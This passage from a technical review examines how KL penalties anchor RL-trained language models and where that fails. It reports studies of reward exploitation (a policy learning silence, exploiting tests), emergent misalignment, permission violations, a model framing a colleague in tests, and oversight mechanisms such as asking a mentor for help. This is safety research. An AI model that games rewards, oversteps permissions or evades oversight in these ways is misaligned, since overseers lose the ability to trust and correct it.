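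They first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the policy did not learn at all. So they built a hard KL budget into the network. Before each token, the network output how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's own probabilities with Mixtral's in the proportion that used that amount. The budget rose gradually over the first half of training to its final value of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

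With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get empty replies from the student, which count as neutral and earn half the maximum reward. Much of the policy's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into each conversation. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the teacher was silent only some of the time.

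GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Ten nats are enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy is further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the coin example predicts. But they didn't measure this. Web text contains broken and badly formatted transcripts, and if it has enough empty turns, Mixtral may have imitated its data quite faithfully.

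The experiment does not confirm the theory's claim that the exploit is simple because "earn the most reward" is a short instruction, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The runs do support the idea that an optimizer can redirect an imitator towards simple, un-humanlike behaviour with little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the base model and the training were too weak to test the full theory, and that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm. The sample was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the policy had learned too little.

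Their paper says that all leading language models are tied to a base policy by a KL penalty, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Wang and colleagues cite two 2025 training recipes for reasoning models that drop the penalty, one on the grounds that a large divergence is acceptable if it supports better reasoning. Dropping the penalty avoids a false sense of security, but it also removes whatever protection the penalty gave.

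### Why the total budget matters more than the average

Developers often track KL divergence per token. This average can hide a switch in the policy's behavior, because the switch adds to the total divergence only once and its effect on the average shrinks as the text gets longer. A switch that adds 10 nats raises the average by 0.039 nats per token over 256 tokens, but by only 0.001 over 10,000.

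Cohen and colleagues halved the average divergence per token by continuing training with 512-token conversations and the same total budgets. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of each conversation came after the switch. They recommend that practitioners think in terms of total divergence.

A cap on the average has the opposite problem, because it allows a large total over a long run. At 0.02 nats per token, it allows about 5 nats for a 256-token reply and 200 for a 10,000-token task. The designer should therefore cap the total over the longest period in which one harmful plan could unfold. For a chatbot, that might be a conversation. The period should be longer for an agent that carries notes between sessions, because resetting the total each session would let the policy make the switch again every time.

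The drawback of a lifetime cap is that it leaves very little divergence for each action. If an agent writes 10 million tokens with a cap of 10 nats, it has an average of a millionth of a nat per token. It can still depart sharply from the reference a few times, but it can't make small improvements all the time.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a more cautious imitator, introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to ask the human to choose.

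For example, suppose three models remain plausible, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 90% | 80% | 60% | 81% | 60% |
| Wait | 10% | 20% | 30% | 17% | 10% |
| Exploit | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 30% |

An optimizer can make the exploit certain at a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the weighted average, but not at any finite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

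The guarantee assumes that the true human policy is among the plausible models. The pessimistic probability of every action is then at most the human's, so the log ratios in KL(learned to pessimistic) are at least as large as those in KL(learned to human). A policy that keeps the first KL within a budget therefore keeps the second within it too. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

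The imitator ranks the models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least a threshold α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true policy started with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million, α must be at most 10⁻⁸ for this bound to guarantee 99% confidence. But nobody knows w in advance, and a smaller α keeps more models, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

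Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rarer, because the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum over all time. This still permits many requests. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the human would get about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Their simulation went much better than the theory guarantees. An imitator learned to pass on restaurant preferences for three clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times, or in roughly 4% of cases where a client wanted a recommendation, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. With the same settings, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of any practical length. However, the true policy was certain to be among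 the models, which made the simulation easier in an important way.

That assumption is the weakest part of the guarantee when applied to real people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that some mismatch between a person and any computational model is inevitable, and they leave approximate versions to later research. Computation is a second obstacle, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues described a practical approximation as an open question. They suggest an ensemble of models may be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

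The remedy also limits what the system can do. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the same steps to reach it. The objection is a good one, but a budget leaves some room above human level. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy could match the best of a person's 60,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues hope for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

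### Other ways to act on uncertainty

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL anchor and use the imitator's weakness as a safety mechanism. Their agent maximizes reward in an environment where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for rewards as low as −L. After a simple unprecedented event, an open-minded predictor assigns some probability to rewards being −L from then on. This lowers the predicted value of continuing, and when that value falls to −1, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 999, a 0.2% probability of permanent −L rewards is enough to trigger the handover.

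They prove that, for large enough L, the optimizing policy is never the first to cause an event with a short description. So if the mentors would never cause such an event, the agent won't either. In the long run, the agent also does at least about as well as its best mentor, while handing over less and less often. But L has to double for each extra bit in the event's description, which also doubles the proved limit on safety handovers.

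The agent treats harmless novelty as dangerous too, so it may never reach an outcome that its mentors can't reach first. It could also build a successor without the safeguard, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. Like the pessimistic imitator that uses all programs as its models, the agent can't be computed exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether its balance of safety and performance suits real tasks.

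*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical related method that uses existing models. It assumes that s of k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each of the k models gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

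Suppose two safe models give an exploit a probability of one in a million and a third gives it 50%. Choosing a model at random would produce the exploit about 17% of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling produces it at most R times in a million. In general, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture, and with R = 4 it always gave an answer. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%.

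The main obstacle for language models is a lack of overlap. Two safe models may word a long answer so differently that each assigns the other's version a very low probability, and the algorithm then nearly always abstains. It works better for short, constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions. The method also won't catch flaws that the models share, and Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) work on many models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method, and proposes identifying those models and excluding them from the vote. Before replacing a KL reference, the approach would still need to be tested against a policy trained to exploit it.

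An agent can also use a simpler test of novelty to decide when to ask for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over the whole run. The method needs a measure of distance that reflects danger, which is easier to find for a robot's position than for a conversation.

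### When the reference is too sure of itself

Robot policies trained on demonstrations can fail in the opposite way, because the anchor becomes too strong in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) examines reference policies in which a neural network sets the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over actions. Training fits the network to the demonstrations but does nothing to make the variance high elsewhere. On a simulated door-opening task, the variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, where the network had the least information about what the expert would do.

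KL divergence includes the squared gap between the policy's and the reference's average actions, divided by twice the reference's variance, so a gap of 0.5 adds 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The policy then receives a very large penalty for departing from what is little more than a guess. The training gradient also grows as the variance shrinks, so learning can become unstable.

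To isolate the effect of the reference policy's variance, Rudner and colleagues changed it while keeping the policy's average actions fixed. Those actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the variance shrank from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and gradients exploded, and the learned policy's returns fell or collapsed. The same reference actions could therefore help or ruin training, depending on the variance. Setting a minimum variance prevents the explosion, but the reference still pulls the policy towards bad actions in unfamiliar states.

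Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance rises with distance from its data. On the door task, they compared several ways of setting the variance while keeping the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. The learned policy's success rate reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's variance, but never exceeded about 20% with variances from neural networks, including ensembles. The extra computation was modest for small datasets, with one training epoch on a running task going from 12 to 16 seconds with 1,000 data points, but it rose to 47 seconds with 15,000.

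A Gaussian process loosens the anchor in unfamiliar states. The resulting exploration helps learning, and Rudner and colleagues count it as a benefit, but it doesn't make the anchor safer, because nobody has checked the reward in those states. A designer worried about reward exploits would want the robot to hand over to a person or a recovery controller there, or at least to return to familiar states. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) takes the last approach. Its reward, based on the log ratio between a policy trained on demonstrations and a prior, encourages the robot to stay near the demonstrated states and to return to them when it strays.

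## How far behaviour drifts on things the reward does not score

A developer who trains a language model on mathematics or code usually wants the rest of its behaviour to stay the same. The model should still refuse dangerous requests, admit ignorance and follow instructions. The reward depends only on whether answers are correct, so if these traits remain, something else must have preserved them. A KL penalty may do this, and so may the way reinforcement learning collects its data, which seems to keep models near their starting point even without a penalty.

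### Fifteen traits before and after training

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and on programming problems. They compared SFT on reference solutions with RLVR, and measured 15 traits before and after. These included refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the evidence), stereotyping, accepting correction or shutdown, and following formatting instructions. Four models and 15 traits give 60 combinations:

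| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the shift, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Combinations that shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Combinations that stayed within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

All three RLVR shifts occurred in the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. It resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it made up facts more often.

A margin of 5 points is wide for some traits. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests before training and 95% afterwards could count as unchanged, although it now complies five times as often. Each combination also averages the mathematics and programming runs, so opposite shifts can cancel. SFT shifted the individual benchmark scores behind these averages by a mean of 8.76 points, and one score fell by 67.6 points.

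Part of the gap between SFT and RLVR may come from the training settings. SFT used two to four times RLVR's learning rate and more than twice as many updates, and each setting was run only once. The RLVR runs had a KL penalty, but β was only 0.005, the same weak setting as in some of Shah and colleagues' runs. Elcock and colleagues did not run RLVR without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown, though it was probably small at that strength.

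Stopping SFT early would not have helped much. One model trained on mathematics had already lost 7.4 points on instruction following at the first checkpoint tested, and 11.8 by the end. Sycophancy sometimes drifted early and then partly recovered. The model's internal activations kept moving away from the original throughout training, so a recovered score doesn't mean that the model has returned to its old state.

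### The penalty also undoes improvements

In a separate experiment, Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT. They used two of the models, each with 3 billion parameters, and counted 112 individual benchmark scores:

| β | Average shift (points) | Scores that shifted | Scores that stayed within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
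| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty roughly halved the drift. Here β weighs divergence against the imitation loss instead of a reward, so these values don't apply to reinforcement learning.

Reducing drift can make behaviour worse as well as better. In the main experiment, 28 of the 60 SFT shifts were improvements and 30 were for the worse. The penalty pulls the model back towards the reference in both cases, and Elcock and colleagues saw it reverse some beneficial changes as β grew. If training makes a sycophantic model more candid, a strong anchor will restore some of the sycophancy. Readers can't see this if a developer reports only the average size of the drift, so they also need the direction of each change.

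Elcock and colleagues also don't report task accuracy for each β. A penalty strong enough to prevent all learning would reduce drift to zero, so without these figures we can't tell how much of the improvement at β = 0.5 came from the model learning less mathematics.

### When theory predicts no change in safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a condition under which RLVR leaves safety alone. Let w be e^(reward/β), the factor by which the optimal policy under a KL penalty reweights each response. If s is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the average of s under the new policy is the reference's average of s × w divided by its average of w. Subtracting the original average of s gives

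change in safety = covariance of s and w under the reference / average of w under the reference

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof shows it is an equality. The covariance is negative when unsafe responses tend to get higher rewards. If safety and reward are independent under the reference, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same at any β.

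To see what happens without independence, suppose an agent has a task and a rule to respect, and 100 attempts by the reference model turn out like this:

| | Succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Respects the rule | 9 | 81 |
| Breaks the rule | 9 | 1 |

The reference follows the rule 90% of the time, but breaking it succeeds far more often. If success earns 1 unit of reward, the optimal policy follows the rule 81% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5 and 51% at β = 0.2. As β shrinks further, the figure approaches 50%, the share of the reference's successful attempts that followed the rule. A designer can estimate this limit before training by sampling the reference model and measuring how many of its successful attempts follow the rule.

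Real tasks can have this structure. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained models on tasks where overstepping a permission could increase reward. Under restricted permissions, the original model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training on task reward alone lowered this to 25.0%, while training that also penalized violations raised it to 91.7%.

Honesty can also covary with reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment meant to reduce sycophancy by rewarding correct true-or-false verdicts. The share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

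Independence is more plausible for ordinary mathematics training, which contains no dangerous requests. If every response to a dangerous request earns the same reward, w is constant and the formula predicts no change in how the policy responds. But the formula treats each prompt separately, as if the policy were a lookup table. A real network uses the same parameters for algebra and for refusals, so an update that improves its algebra can also change its refusals. Refusals can therefore drift even when the independence condition holds exactly, and the theorem does not cover this kind of drift.

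Cho and colleagues also give a bound for cases where independence fails. The safety rate changes by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference. Since the safety rate lies between 0 and 1, it can't change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once χ² reaches 1. A modest change in the policy is enough to reach that point. For example, if a model solves half its problems and training removes the failed attempts while keeping the successful ones in the same proportions, every successful response becomes twice as likely. This gives a χ² of exactly 1 and a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats.

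We can tighten the bound by applying the same proof to the deviation of s from its average. The change is then at most √(χ² × s̄(1 − s̄)), where s̄ is the reference's safety rate. If that rate is 99%, it can fall by at most 10 percentage points when χ² is 1, and the bound stops ruling out any fall only when χ² reaches 99. Like the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, neither version is useful for a model that has moved many nats from its reference.

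### What the safety benchmarks found

Cho and colleagues then tested six RLVR models and two SFT models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets and used a classifier to judge the answers. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. They conclude that RLVR maintains safety guardrails.

The average hides a split, which shows up clearly on the largest dataset, with 1,000 prompts. All the models come from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models:

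| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| 7B Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 7B Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 32B Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Math 7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Math 7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
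| 32B Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| 32B Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Four of the six RLVR runs made the model somewhat less safe. The average improved because of the two runs that started from Math 7B, which already answered most harmful requests and so had little safety to lose. The Instruct models are more relevant to a developer who wants to preserve existing refusals. The 32B model's rise of 5.8 points is nearly four standard errors, though the same model hardly changed on the four smaller datasets.

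These increases are still much smaller than those after SFT, but the SFT models also learned more. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the 32B model scored 13.3% before training, 16.7% after RLVR, and 53.3% and 60.0% after the two SFT runs. The 7B base model is better evidence that RLVR can teach a lot with little drift. Its score on another mathematics benchmark rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its rate of harmful answers rose by only 2.1 points.

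The KL penalty can hardly explain that. In their own training runs, Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model, so one correct answer offsets the penalty for 10,000 nats of divergence in the 7B models and 1,000 nats in the 32B model.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found much larger differences between reasoning models and instruction-tuned models of the same size. They grouped the reasoning models by training method. The distilled models had learned from the outputs of a stronger model:

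| | Instruction-tuned | RL (GRPO) | SFT | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 31.4% | 41.9% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 14.4% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of simple moral questions | 0.5% | 15.8% | 82.7% | 32.0% |
| Refusals of questions about events after the model's training data ended | 24.5% | 16.7% | 77.4% | 8.2% |

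In the last two rows, the RL models refuse more often when they should answer and less often when they should admit they don't know. A single refusal rate could hide both changes.

These results don't necessarily contradict the smaller drift in the other two studies. Kini and colleagues compared publicly released models with baselines, not one model before and after a single training run, so the differences include the effects of everything the developers did in between. On toxicity prompts, their 1.5-billion-parameter RL model was 346 nats from the instruction-tuned baseline, and the distilled model of the same size was 357 nats from it. The two distances may be similar because the RL training started from a distilled model, in which case most of the drift came before the reinforcement learning. The before-and-after studies are more informative about what RLVR itself does, but someone about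 to replace a chat model with a released reasoning model needs the comparison that Kini and colleagues made.

Kini and colleagues suggest reporting KL divergence on sensitive prompts as a warning signal. It can't replace testing the behaviour itself, because the distilled models were about as far from the baseline as the RL model but had much less extra toxicity. (The divergences come from the smallest models, whereas the toxicity figures average over several sizes.)

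### Why reinforcement learning may stay close without a penalty

If the penalties in these RLVR runs were too weak to matter, something else kept the models close. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute it to on-policy data, meaning the model learns from responses it has just produced. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, yet scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the models improved on the new task. SFT models that reached the same level on the new task lost much more of their earlier ability.

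To separate the possible causes, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions:

| | Learns only from good answers | Also learns from bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

The difference came from the source of the answers. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to sampling answers from the current model and imitating the correct ones. So a developer who prefers imitation can get much of the benefit by training the model to imitate its own correct answers, sampling new answers as it improves.

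The theoretical explanation treats training as two repeated steps. The first keeps only the successful responses from the current policy, and the second fits the policy to them. Filtering preserves the relative odds of any two successful responses. It produces the policy with the smallest KL(learned to initial) among all policies that always succeed, which is also the policy a KL penalty gives as β shrinks to zero. Its divergence from the initial policy is ln(1/p), where p is the initial success rate. That is 0.69 nats if the model initially solves half its problems, and 4.6 nats if it solves 1%. Imitating someone else's solutions has no such limit, because they may be worded in ways the model would almost never produce.

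By the same calculation, a rare exploit stays rare if honest solutions are common. If the model solves half its problems honestly and exploits a flaw in the tests once in a million attempts, filtering raises the exploit rate to about two in a million. If honest solutions are also one in a million, half the successes are exploits, and the final policy uses the exploit half the time. On-policy training therefore offers the least protection on problems that are too hard for the model.

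Ordinary reinforcement learning can lose variety and end up further from the initial policy than the theorem predicts. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible answer. A small gradient step raises the logit of each correct answer in proportion to that answer's current probability. If two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 10%, the first logit rises four times as fast, and the gap between the answers widens. The theorem also assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and a convex set of policies, but the policies a neural network can represent may not form a convex set.

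Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forward KL, KL(initial to trained), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. They measured it on the new task's prompts. Forward KL is the direction that is sensitive to dropped behaviours. In the classifier, reverse KL explained 93%, and the size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. A developer can track the divergence during training without testing every old skill.

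They measured forgetting with tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and instruction following, so the results don't show directly whether models still refuse the requests they refused before training. They also didn't study models as large as the leading systems, or training on responses from an older version of the policy, which large runs often use.

### When narrow harmful training spreads

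Drift can also be much more dramatic. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful code or advice, then asked it general questions and new questions from the same field. Another language model judged the answers:

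| Training data | Harmful answers to general questions: no penalty → penalty | Harmful answers in the same field: no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty cut the spread to general questions by 90% to 92%, although the rate stayed well above the untrained model's 0.08%. It also stopped the model from learning much of what the examples taught. This may be useful when the examples are harmful, but the penalty also suppresses harmless unfamiliar behaviour. When Kaczér and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the penalized models stayed at 0% to 1%. On questions in Faroese, a more realistic task, the penalty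 did no harm.

In these experiments, and in the SFT experiment by Elcock and colleagues, training computed the penalty only on the fine-tuning examples. It never directly compared the two models on general questions or requests they should refuse, so any protection there had to carry over from the training examples. Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much worse than the original model did. This reduced harmful answers to general questions to between 0.3% and 1.5%, lower than with the KL penalty on all four datasets, and the model learned its narrow task as well as before. Its answers were incoherent more often than with the penalty, but less often than with no defence.

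The protection may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. A provider who lets customers fine-tune a model would therefore need to apply the defence in every later round of training.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Kaczér and colleagues ran each setting once, although the ranking of the defences held up when they repeated some of the judging with a stronger model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that rates of emergent misalignment change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once.

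A training method that taught the narrow task equally well without changing behaviour outside it would be useful. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found no strong example of a model with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss, so changing the schedule did not clearly limit the spread without also weakening the learning.

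Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment when a model learns to exploit its reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) trained four open-weight models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. In one set of runs, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. These runs set the penalty weight β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02, and the models learned to exploit the tests for most of these values. The effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the average rate of misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In a test of whether it would frame a colleague, it did so 18% of the time in both cases. Passing the programming tests earned 4 units of reward, so before any rescaling by the training algorithm, a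 successful exploit could offset the penalty on 200 nats of divergence even at the highest β.

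## How much capability the anchor costs

A KL penalty hardly restrains an RLVR run when β is 0.001 or below. Several developers have removed the penalty because they thought it was limiting what their models could learn. Whether they were right depends on the penalty's strength and on whether the reference model could already sometimes do what training is meant to teach.

### Why some recipes dropped the penalty

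The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a small KL penalty. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used none. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model as one of DeepSeek's own runs, using ordinary PPO and a simple rule-based reward, and scored higher than that run on three mathematics and science benchmarks after a tenth as many training steps. So large-scale training can work without the penalty. But the two recipes also used different algorithms, so this comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on capability.

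The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two more direct tests. When the Open-Reasoner-Zero team added a penalty to its recipe, responses grew much less during training. The team had reason to see this as a drawback, because longer responses give a reasoning model more room to work through a problem. The Skywork-OR1 developers ran a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter model. The policy's divergence from the reference model soon fell towards zero, the policy stopped exploring, and accuracy on competition problems levelled off, so they dropped the penalty. Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo also left it out, but Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and still improved substantially.

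*DAPO* (2025) argues more generally that the restriction is unnecessary for a model learning to write long chains of reasoning, because such a model can move far from where it began, whereas a chatbot trained on human preferences should stay close to its initial model. This argument is incomplete, because a model may need to change how it reasons about algebra without needing to change how it treats a dangerous request. *DAPO* also scores answers with a fixed rule (1 if right, −1 if wrong) instead of a reward model, which removes one common source of exploits. The rule works for mathematics problems with known answers but is less reassuring for programming, where Beigi and colleagues' model learned to exploit incomplete tests.

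ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling the policy back towards a much weaker model. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. But resets also remove any fixed limit on the policy's total distance from the original model, as they do when used to prevent reward exploitation.

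Sometimes developers remove the penalty only because of hardware limits. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the technical report on a science and mathematics model, reports that they did so because the policy and the reference didn't both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. This isn't evidence that the penalty was harmful, and a project with two GPUs is a poor guide to what the largest open-weight developers do. The penalty also hasn't disappeared from research. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a β of 0.001 was still the documented default.

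### Controlled comparisons

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three rewards, each with β = 0.001 and with no penalty. The figures are average accuracies over five benchmarks:

| Reward | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.37% | 53.97% |
| Correctness plus a bonus for short responses | 52.64% | 52.82% |
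| Correctness plus a bonus for responses closely tied to the question | 54.13% | 53.31% |

The model scored 41.48% before training, so in the first row the penalty reduced a gain of about 12.5 points by 0.6. Chance could easily explain that difference. With this number of test questions, its standard error is also about 0.6 points if we treat the two models' results as independent, and repeating the training with different random seeds would add further variation.

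In the last row, removing the penalty lowered accuracy and shortened responses from 602 tokens to 560. The bonus in that row comes from the model's own probabilities and doesn't check correctness. Han and colleagues suggest that the bonus dominated the reward, so without the penalty the policy optimized the bonus at the expense of accuracy.

We should expect small effects at this setting, because the reward for one correct answer offsets the penalty on 1,000 nats of divergence. The comparison measures how a very weak anchor affects capability, so it is not a good estimate for an anchor strong enough to keep a rewarded behaviour rare.

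Jiao and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and measured how often it solved a problem within four attempts. They also measured the original model's average surprise per token on the trained model's reasoning, which is lower when the original model predicts that reasoning better.

| Training | Solved within four attempts | Original model's surprise (nats per token) |
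|---|---|---|
| No penalty, best checkpoint (step 200) | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| No penalty, stopped at step 120 | 53.1% | 0.114 |

The weak penalty barely lowered the success rate and didn't make the reasoning any more predictable. The strong penalty did, but it lowered the success rate by 5.4 points. Stopping training earlier made the reasoning just as predictable and lowered the success rate by 2.4 points. The standard errors on the success rates are around 2 points, so the ranking of those two options is uncertain, but a developer should at least try early stopping before using a strong penalty.

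Removing the penalty does not fix a model's failure to learn certain problems. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) studies problems that stay unsolved in training even though the initial model occasionally answers them correctly. If the correct answers are improbable under the reference, the penalty might cancel the reward for them before the policy can learn. The researchers trained without the penalty and, separately, loosened PPO's limit on how far each update can raise a token's probability. They concluded that the low initial probability of the correct answers does not explain why the model fails to learn these problems.

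### When removing the anchor costs capability

An anchor can also preserve capability, especially when the reward is unreliable. The clearest case is the mathematics model that Ackermann and colleagues trained on a fallible judge's scores without a penalty, which lost nearly all its ability. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies models rewarded for their own certainty instead of for correct programs. These models can collapse, becoming more certain without becoming more accurate. A penalty with β = 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

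Another way to lose less capability is to anchor only the behavior worth keeping. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses models that learn one skill after another. Its penalty is meant to preserve the relative probabilities of different correct answers to earlier tasks, without also fixing how often the model answers correctly. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without the part that preserves earlier abilities forgot much of its mathematics. Estimating the penalty from larger batches seemed to improve retention with little effect on new tasks. This method suits a developer who wants to keep old skills, but it protects only tasks for which someone can identify correct answers, which may exclude tasks such as refusing a request politely.

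### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

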